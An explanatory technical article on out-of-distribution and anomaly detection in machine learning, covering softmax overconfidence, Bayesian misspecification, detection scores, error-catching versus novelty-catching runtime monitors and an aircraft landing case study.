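# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection: how a learned model can notice that it is failing

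## What it means for a model to notice that it is failing

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the part of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. It overlaps with anomaly detection, an older subject in statistics that looks for observations very unlike most others. Both exist because a trained model gives an answer to any input, and the answer alone does not show whether the model had any basis for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs. Shown a picture of an aeroplane, it still outputs "cat" or "dog", and it can do so with high confidence if the picture shares the features that separated cats from dogs in training.

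A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog become probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. Logits of −4 and −7 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. A picture that scores poorly on both classes can therefore get the same confident label as a good photograph of a cat. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its top class received an average probability of 91 per cent.

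### Why learning within a fixed set of hypotheses does not help

Further training on cats and dogs does not solve the problem. It changes the network's parameters, but whatever their values, the network still outputs two probabilities that sum to one and has no output for "neither".

Bayesian updating has the same limit. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The rescaling keeps the set's total probability at one, however badly all the hypotheses predict. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, remark that such an agent must already partially believe the truth before it can come to know it.

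A model is misspecified when its set of hypotheses does not contain the true process. An example is an agent whose only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 50 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, when it actually lands heads 90 per cent of the time. In the formal definition in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), an agent is correctly specified if at least one parameter value reproduces the true probabilities in every situation the agent can meet, and misspecified otherwise.

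Suppose 100 tosses give 90 heads. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, favours a 60 per cent chance of heads over a 50 per cent chance by about 1.4 million to one. An agent who began undecided between the two is now more than 99.9999 per cent sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis. Yet a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads would give 90 or more heads less than once in ten billion such trials.

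Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far each hypothesis falls short of the truth. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) writes it as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where P is the true distribution, Q the hypothesis, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using Q when P is true. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.37 per toss for the 50 per cent hypothesis and 0.23 for the 60 per cent one. The gap of roughly 0.14 per toss adds up over 100 tosses to about 14, and e to that power gives the ratio of more than a million.

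Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the model is wrong, enough data will concentrate the posterior on a limited set of hypotheses. This set may have more than one member, and the posterior need not settle down within it. For much richer models, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. The agent thus moves towards the least bad hypothesis available and usually grows more certain as it does. Li and colleagues found a counterpart in image classifiers when they used epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a model's parameters that more training data would reduce, to detect unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and detection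 got worse.

Gelman and Shalizi doubt that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is a small technical fix. Somebody would have to specify how probable the data are if none of the listed hypotheses holds, and even then the addition could change the posterior substantially. Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier has similar problems. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

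So the check has to come from outside the updating. Gelman and Shalizi recommend the posterior predictive check, which means simulating many data sets from the fitted model, computing some summary of each, and seeing whether the real data would look out of place among them. For the coin, about 95 per cent of the simulated runs would have between 50 and 70 heads, and the real 90 would fall far outside that range. This check needs no rival hypothesis, whereas a likelihood ratio can only show that one named model does worse than another. In their work on American elections, plots of this kind showed that a model with the same effect of income in every state did not fit. Once they let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

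Researchers disagree over whether such a check must stand outside Bayesian reasoning. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a posterior only ranks the available values as more or less bad, but would rather expand the model than test it in isolation. In Kruschke's example, a straight line is fitted to data from a curve. A summary statistic designed to pick up curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, too large to reject the line. When a quadratic term was added to the model, its estimated coefficient was 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26. This is a fair warning that a check catches only the discrepancies its statistic measures. A check is still needed, though, because an analyst had to look at the plot and think of a curve before adding the term.

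### Kinds of change between training and use

The training distribution is the process that generated the training data, which determines how often each input occurs and which answer goes with it. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that process and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) splits the distribution into two parts, P(X) for the inputs and P(Y|X) for the correct answer given an input, either of which can change.

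In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If the training pictures show dogs on grass, a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift, and the correct answer is still "dog". In semantic shift, some inputs belong to unknown classes, which the model was not trained to recognise, such as a fox shown to a cat-dog classifier. In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. Models that predict electricity demand from the time, temperature and humidity become less accurate as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy, because demand is then different at the same hour and in the same weather.

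Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues treat semantic and concept shift as one category, although a fox has no correct label among the available ones, while the electricity forecast has a correct value that has changed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model stays accurate, and semantic shift to test whether a detector flags the input. A paper on "OOD detection" may therefore cover only new classes.

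Anomaly is a different notion again, because an anomalous sample may still come from the training distribution. Hairless cats are rare in cat photographs, but a large enough collection will have a few. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in the subject to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, and points out that "markedly" needs a number before anyone can use the definition.

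### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

Most detectors reduce an input to a single number, the detection score, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, with an alarm when it falls too low. Moving the threshold trades missed out-of-distribution inputs against false alarms, so researchers evaluate the score in two ways.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, Hendrycks and Gimpel could get 0.90 on noise that their digit classifier labelled with 91 per cent confidence, since the classifier was usually even more confident about genuine digits. Their results varied with the data. The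 AUROC was 0.95 for a classifier of ten kinds of object shown pictures of scenes, but 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, whose style is fairly close to newspaper prose.

The other measure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported that adjusting the softmax score cut FPR@95 from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent. In tests with 14 models trained on the large ImageNet collection, Li and colleagues found an average above 60 per cent for scores based on logits. Each figure applies to a particular pairing of in-distribution and OOD data, not to the method in general.

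Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every correct one, even if it catches every OOD input. For a hospital or a factory, this ratio may matter more than the difference between an AUROC of 0.90 and one of 0.95.

### Three questions about failure

Someone who asks whether a model is failing may be asking whether a particular input is unlike the training data, whether a particular prediction is wrong, or whether the model's whole set of hypotheses is wrong. Different procedures address each question.

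OOD scores, novelty detectors and open-set recognition (classification with the option of answering "unknown") are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. They work on one input at a time and don't need the correct answer. Li and colleagues explain that, in principle, they should estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under some other distribution than under the overall mix of inputs. Nobody can write down the distribution of everything else, so practical scores are substitutes for this ratio.

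Error prediction and the reject option deal with wrong predictions. The reject option lets a classifier withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input, such as the dog in the raincoat, and wrong about a familiar one, such as a blurred photograph that could show either animal. The blurred photograph produces label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known classes is right, whereas the aeroplane calls for doubt that any of them is right.

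A single input is seldom enough to show that the hypotheses are wrong. Evidence has to accumulate through posterior predictive checks, likelihood ratios against a rival model, or statistical tests on a stream of data. Economic theorists study agents who apply such tests to their own beliefs. The distinction matters in practice when there is concept shift. In the electricity example, every input may look ordinary, so a detector that examines only inputs will raise no alarm while the forecasts drift away from actual demand.

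### Origins of the methods

Research on wrong predictions came first. C. K. Chow took up the reject option in 1957 and, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out the optimum rule for rejection and the general relation between errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse whenever p is below 1 − c. With two classes and c = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers when one class has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise declines. The rule assumes correct probabilities and a complete list of classes. The aeroplane violates the second assumption, and later authors added another kind of refusal for such cases. *Machine Learning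 with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes novelty rejection as applying where there was little or no training data.

Novelty became a subject in neural networks with Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users were reluctant to rely on networks because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error. The paper proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined recognition with unknown classes. They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes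 by a plane with the widest possible margin. It labels everything on one side of the plane "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it may well label a raccoon "dog" too. They penalised classifiers for assigning known classes to regions far from the training examples, and required that a classifier be able to reject inputs as unknown.

Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the two lines of research together in 2016. They tested the largest softmax probability as a score both for predicting a classifier's mistakes and for spotting inputs from a different distribution, using images, text and speech. It did well enough to become the baseline for the field. On the ten-object image set, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 for separating right answers from wrong ones and 0.95 for separating the objects from scenes. Nine years later, Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive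 scores on standard benchmarks. But they object that it measures label uncertainty in both tasks, which suits predicting mistakes much better than detecting inputs from a different distribution.

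## Choosing what the alarm should catch: unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Engineers can set an alarm to go off when an input is unfamiliar or when a prediction is wrong. They often build both alarms from the same parts, but the targets differ because a model can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table shows these four cases for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The examples come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022).

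| Input | Prediction | Example | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | accepts | accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" | accepts | rejects |
| Unfamiliar | Right | The cat photograph brightened by a factor of four, still labelled "cat" | rejects | accepts |
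| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A picture of a dinosaur, which none of the ten labels fits | rejects | rejects |

The detectors disagree about the frog and the brightened cat. Accepting the frog lets an error through, while rejecting the cat discards a correct answer. Engineers count that discarded answer as a loss of availability, meaning the system's readiness to do its job. If all unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the third row is empty, because a network with ten labels cannot be right about a dinosaur, but accepting the frog still lets an error through.

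### Grading a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues study runtime monitors, which are components that watch a network in use and discard predictions that look unsafe. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the true one. Any other input is out-of-model-scope. A second network with different weights will probably have a different scope, and so needs a different ideal monitor. The ideal OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data.

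They see OOD detection as a stand-in for catching errors, and one without a clear boundary. Their network was right on 94 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 test images, 80 per cent at a brightness factor of two, 55 per cent at three and 38 per cent at four. No brightness factor marks the point where a photograph stops belonging to the training distribution, whereas anyone with the correct labels can check whether an answer is wrong. A detector that rejected every image at factor two would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

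To measure how much the two targets differ, they used three image collections as familiar data, namely CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and the house-number set SVHN. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected exactly those images. On the new-class sets, it caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. On the altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

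The 93 per cent depends heavily on how many new-class images the test contains, because a perfect OOD detector catches every error on those images and none on familiar ones. Suppose one input in a hundred belongs to a new class and the network gets 6 per cent of familiar images wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, the network makes 100 errors on new classes and 594 on familiar ones, so the perfect detector catches about one error in seven.

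Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors on detecting OOD images and on detecting errors. They compared every pair across the 54 scenarios, and the results differed between the two tasks. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input when its internal features fall outside the range found in training, was clearly the most cautious of the six and caught the largest share of errors, but it had no clear lead in catching OOD images. Someone who chose a monitor from an OOD leaderboard could therefore pass over the one that lets the fewest errors through.

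The choice of target also affects which training data a monitor should be fitted to. One of the tested networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and a monitor fitted to the whole set treats those 127 as normal. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68 per cent.

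*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes Averly and Chao's proposal for "model-specific" OOD detection. The proposal covers both new classes and covariate shift, and defines OOD by the model's prediction results.

### A baseline that is hard to beat

If the alarm should catch errors, we need to know which score finds them best. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They identified four lines of research that aim to prevent silent failures: OOD detection, misclassification detection, uncertainty quantification, and selective classification, which is a modern form of the reject option. Each had its own tests and baselines. For example, they imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. It might fail on a corrupted photograph, a breed of ape missing from the training data, a meerkat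 or a house number. OOD researchers tested their methods only on cases like the last two, while the other groups used almost entirely ordinary test images.

Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on methods from all four groups. They used six image collections, including tissue slides and wildlife-camera photos, and added corrupted images, unfamiliar sub-classes and new classes. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among predictions above a confidence cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs. A method can lower its AURC, which is better, by making the classifier more accurate or by ranking the remaining errors lower in confidence.

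None of the published methods beat the largest softmax probability across the range of failures. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate whether the classifier is right, had a worse AURC than softmax on ordinary wildlife images (0.143 against 0.062). OOD methods did best only on new classes far removed from the training data. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known classes. With a transformer network trained on CIFAR-100, it did better than softmax on one set of new classes (0.222 against 0.255), but on unfamiliar sub-classes of known categories it let through more than twice as many errors (0.158 against 0.070).

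The softmax baseline can also look weaker than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many near-certain probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions from 0.86 to 0.95. This rounding may partly explain some published results in which other methods beat softmax.

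Traub, Bungert and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2022 study, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives too much weight to a few errors made with high confidence. Some of these apparent errors came from images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Their replacement, AUGRC, measures the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted, again averaged over cut-offs. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six collections. Small differences in the 2022 results are therefore unreliable, though a gap as wide as 0.158 to 0.070 is harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

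*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) helps to explain why the best methods for OOD detection are not the best at catching errors. The researchers collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes, chosen by hand to resemble the training images in everything except their class, and ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The newer detectors were barely better than softmax at finding the new classes. Their advantage on older benchmarks came from giving normal scores to familiar images that the network had misclassified. An OOD benchmark rewards this because those images are in-distribution, but a detector meant to catch errors should flag them. The newer detectors also reacted strongly to harmless changes. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich did not change the prediction, but the picture's rank under two of these detectors fell by almost 40 per cent.

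CANARY, a method introduced in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), has since narrowly beaten softmax. The paper examines the errors that an image classifier makes with high confidence, which a system that accepts confident answers will let through. The last layer of features in one of the paper's networks holds 768 numbers, and softmax confidence reduces them to one. Small changes in 767 of the 768 directions barely change that number. CANARY uses part of this discarded information to check whether an input is typical of the class the network assigned to it, and combines the result with softmax.

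They tested CANARY and 19 other scores on five networks trained on ImageNet, using 77 kinds of shifted images: 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, one set of naturally difficult photographs, and one of drawings and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of the 385 combinations on a version of AURC adjusted for the classifier's accuracy, but the margins were small. Average AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on one network, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the weakest of the three that they report in detail. Softmax has a weight between 0.70 and 0.95 in the combined score. Scores designed for OOD detection did much worse, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.42 on one network, which is worse than chance. These scores also did badly on AUGRC, so Jaeger and colleagues' main finding does not depend on the flawed measure.

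CANARY acknowledges that neither softmax nor the typicality check will flag a photograph of a frog if it has all the internal features of a typical ship. The shifted images all show known classes, so the study does not cover inputs from unknown classes, such as dinosaurs.

### Monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), tests three monitors on vision-based landing, where a network locates the runway in a camera image and the system uses that to work out the aircraft's position. Guérin is a co-author, and OOD detection is now a separate category alongside error detection.

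One monitor checks the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The OOD monitor uses only the image, and rejects it if its brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares the values in the network's last layer before the output with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

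The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. A detection counted as right only if the predicted box closely matched the true one. The table gives percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
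| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors, but the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected less than half as many correct predictions as the other. The monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they stopped nearly half. But they also needlessly rejected almost a third of all images, and Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes availability too low for a safety-critical system.

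On images corrupted with a medium level of added brightness, the OOD monitor caught nearly all the network's errors, but it did so by rejecting 98 per cent of the images. The network was wrong on 45.1 per cent of them; the OOD monitor left 0.5 per cent undetected, and the out-of-model-scope monitor left 32.3 per cent. More than half of the images the OOD monitor rejected were ones the network had got right. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruption is rare. Rejecting almost everything may well be the right response when the camera is dazzled, but it doesn't show that the monitor can tell errors from correct predictions. The monitor also depends on someone choosing the right properties to measure. At a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only 6 percentage points of a 39 per cent error rate, about the same as the out-of-model-scope monitor.

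*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, identifies three things to monitor during operation. They are the model's input, its output, and its "situation representation", which Valentin and colleagues take to mean the internal features that connect the two. Checks on operating conditions cover the input, and uncertainty estimates and consistency checks cover the output. Valentin and colleagues consider the internal features the neglected part.

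Valentin and colleagues' own monitor breaks those features down into 512 recurring patterns and checks whether enough of the ones relevant to a runway are present. Using 34 patterns, it distinguished images containing the runway from images with all four runway corners out of frame, with an AUROC of 0.96. A missing runway is an easy case, whereas an error of just over two pixels on a visible runway can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. They call the images without the runway out-of-model-scope, meaning that the model has not found the features it needs, while Guérin and colleagues use the term for any input that the model gets wrong. The використання of "OOD" varies too. Dario and colleagues restrict it to checks on the input, while Valentin and colleagues use it for disagreement among the outputs of several models. Anyone comparing such systems therefore has to look at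 what each monitor measures.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count, but this holds only when the inputs are labelled. An approach to a runway in weather that nobody has photographed has no label. Dario and colleagues call the model's scope "purely theoretical" because drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input. Developers can measure error detection only on the kinds of shift they have thought to collect and label, and a monitor that does well on those may fail on others. A brightness check needs no labels, and engineers can set it up before they train a network. Such a check doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, as the frosted blur shows, but it requires less knowledge in advance.

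A correct answer may also be luck. If a cat-dog classifier receives pictures from a broken camera and in effect guesses, it will be right about half the time. A benchmark based on errors will penalise a monitor for rejecting those correct guesses, even though nobody should rely on them. The brightened cat in the table is a milder case. The network classified it correctly but misclassified 62 per cent of images at that brightness, so an operator who knew only the brightness would have had little reason to accept "cat". Guérin and colleagues themselves suggest a definition that accounts for luck, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has fixed. Because this definition applies to sets, it suits tests on a stream of data better than an alarm for single inputs.

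Good results on the training distribution are no evidence about how a model will do on inputs from elsewhere. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, goes too far when it justifies OOD detection on the grounds that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. If that includes images at twice the normal brightness, the claim is wrong for the four out of five that the model still gets right. One definition in the survey by Yang and colleagues says that OOD detection looks for samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, the designer has to decide which unfamiliar inputs the model ought to handle.

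This decision affects training. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating altered images of known classes as OOD contradicts the aim of building models that generalise. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of outlier images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10 per cent.

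### Which target suits which use

Wrong predictions are the better target when a classifier has a fixed set of classes and someone can label a realistic sample of its work. For example, a hospital that wants software to pass doubtful scans to a radiologist cares about any misread scan, whether or not the scanner was a familiar model. Softmax confidence, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, is the sensible starting point, and any replacement should have to beat it on the hospital's own images, including some from other scanners.

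An alarm should catch new classes when the purpose is to find them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention data collection and continual learning, in which a system adds classes over time. A biologist sorting wildlife photographs may want to see every animal that the classifier has no name for, and would have little use for an alarm that mostly flags blurred deer. Some tasks, such as monitoring a machine for unusual vibrations, have no classifier and therefore no predictions to check, so the alarm can only measure how unfamiliar an input is.

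Input checks are worth using where sensors can fail, labels are scarce and stopping does little harm compared with a mistake. For a system that must also keep working, Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in series. The first checks operating conditions, the second checks the image, and the third uses the network's internal values to make finer decisions about the inputs that remain. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. A needless alarm takes some of a pilot's attention if the pilot can take over, but if nobody can, rejecting a third of all images may itself be a hazard.

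## Scoring a single input with a trained classifier

An alarm for single inputs usually consists of a formula and a threshold that engineers add to a classifier after training. Researchers call such detectors post-hoc. They suit networks that learned from huge, sometimes private, image collections and that most users could never retrain. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes, or download one.
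2. Choose a detection score.
3. Compute the score for normal inputs that the network did not train on, and set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of them, usually 95 per cent.
4. Compute the score of each new input, and either accept the input or flag it.

The inputs in step 3 must be held out because a network fits its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set on the training data would reject too many new normal inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, chance can still move the true acceptance rate about 1.4 percentage points above or below 95%. No step requires an example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

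### Scores computed from the logits

Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k. The largest softmax probability is then

max_k e^f_k(x) / Σ_j e^f_j(x),

and a low value raises the alarm. The case for it is empirical. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that the probability tends to be lower for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers, even though it is a poor measure of confidence by itself. They blamed the exponential function, which grows so fast that a small rise in one logit can shift the probabilities a great deal. An even spread across the classes is therefore uncommon, even for inputs that belong to none of them.

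The maximum logit score is simply max_k f_k(x). A logit measures how strongly an input matches a class, so an input that matches no class should have a low maximum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits,

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^f_k(x),

which they call the energy. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so a high value raises the alarm.

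Two inputs to a three-class network show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | −4.07 |
| 9, 6, 5 | 0.94 | 9 | −9.07 |

For the first input, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing 54.6 by 58.3 gives a softmax probability of 0.94, and the logarithm of 58.3 is 4.07. The second input's logits are all higher by 5. This shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as it did for the cat and dog logits in the first section, but it lowers the energy by 5.

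Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues express this as an identity in which the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In the example, −4.07 + 4 and −9.07 + 9 both give −0.07. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector could use. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

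Energy and maximum logit are closely related scores. The negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes. The difference is largest when many classes have logits near the maximum.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so training need not make their overall level track familiarity. The results are therefore mixed. On CIFAR-10, energy cut the average FPR@95 from 51 to 33 per cent, but AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 and fell on two of the six test sets. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared scores on 44 networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The average FPR@95 was 53.0 per cent for energy, 52.7 for softmax and 49.0 for maximum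 logit. On one of the better networks, energy had an FPR@95 of 27 per cent and softmax 37, but on a standard ResNet-50, energy had 96 per cent and softmax 72. The level of the logits is useful in some networks and misleading in others, so an engineer has to test it on the network in question.

### Distances between features

The layer before the logits represents the input as a list of numbers, often around a thousand, called its features. Distance scores measure how far these features are from those of the training data.

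The Mahalanobis distance requires two things from the training set: the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around their class averages. The distance from an input with features φ(x) to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each direction against its normal variation. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10, then a gap of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first and only 0.25 in the second. Using one matrix for all classes amounts to assuming that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

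Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails badly in many networks. The length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) varied far more than it would if the assumption held, both within and between classes. Inputs with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not, so plain black or single-coloured images often passed as normal. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing anything else. In one network, this reduced the share of images accepted from NINCO, a hand-checked set of pictures from outside the ImageNet classes, from 58 to 31 per cent. Across all 44 networks and five test sets, average FPR@95 fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. The change did not help networks whose vectors already had similar lengths, which supports the explanation.

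*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. Its score, VarRatio, is the logarithm of the smallest class distance minus the logarithm of the variance of all the class distances. An input is rated more unusual if it is far from its nearest class or about equally far from every class. VarRatio has no constant to tune and beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

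Nearest-neighbour scores do not depend on any assumption about the shape of a class. The score is the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest training example, as described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025). Using the k-th example instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making a strange input look normal. However, the system must store and search the training features. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard set of tests for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that such methods can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax or maximum logit, which add almost nothing to the network's running time. They also warn that stored features may expose private training data.

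Stoica and colleagues' own score measures how far the features would have to move before the network chose a different class, averaged over the other classes. This distance tends to be larger for familiar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the score had an average FPR@95 of 14 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for nearest neighbours. But the unfamiliar images in that test were house numbers, textures and scenes, which look little like the training data.

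### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They learn to agree on inputs like the training data, but nothing in training forces them to agree elsewhere. A common measure of their disagreement is

H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m),

where p_m is the list of class probabilities from network m, and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal.

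Suppose two networks look at a blurred photograph and each gives cat and dog 50 per cent. The average is also 50-50, so the entropy of the average and the average of the networks' entropies are both 0.69, and the disagreement is zero. If instead one network is 95 per cent sure of "cat" and the other is 95 per cent sure of "dog", the average is still 50-50, but each network's own entropy is only 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. The measure therefore separates epistemic uncertainty from label uncertainty, which the averaged probabilities cannot do.

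An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Networks that have the same weakness will also give the same wrong answer, so agreement is weak evidence that an input is familiar. The main results table in OpenOOD v1.5 doesn't include this kind of ensemble, so it offers no direct comparison with the other scores.

### Setting the threshold

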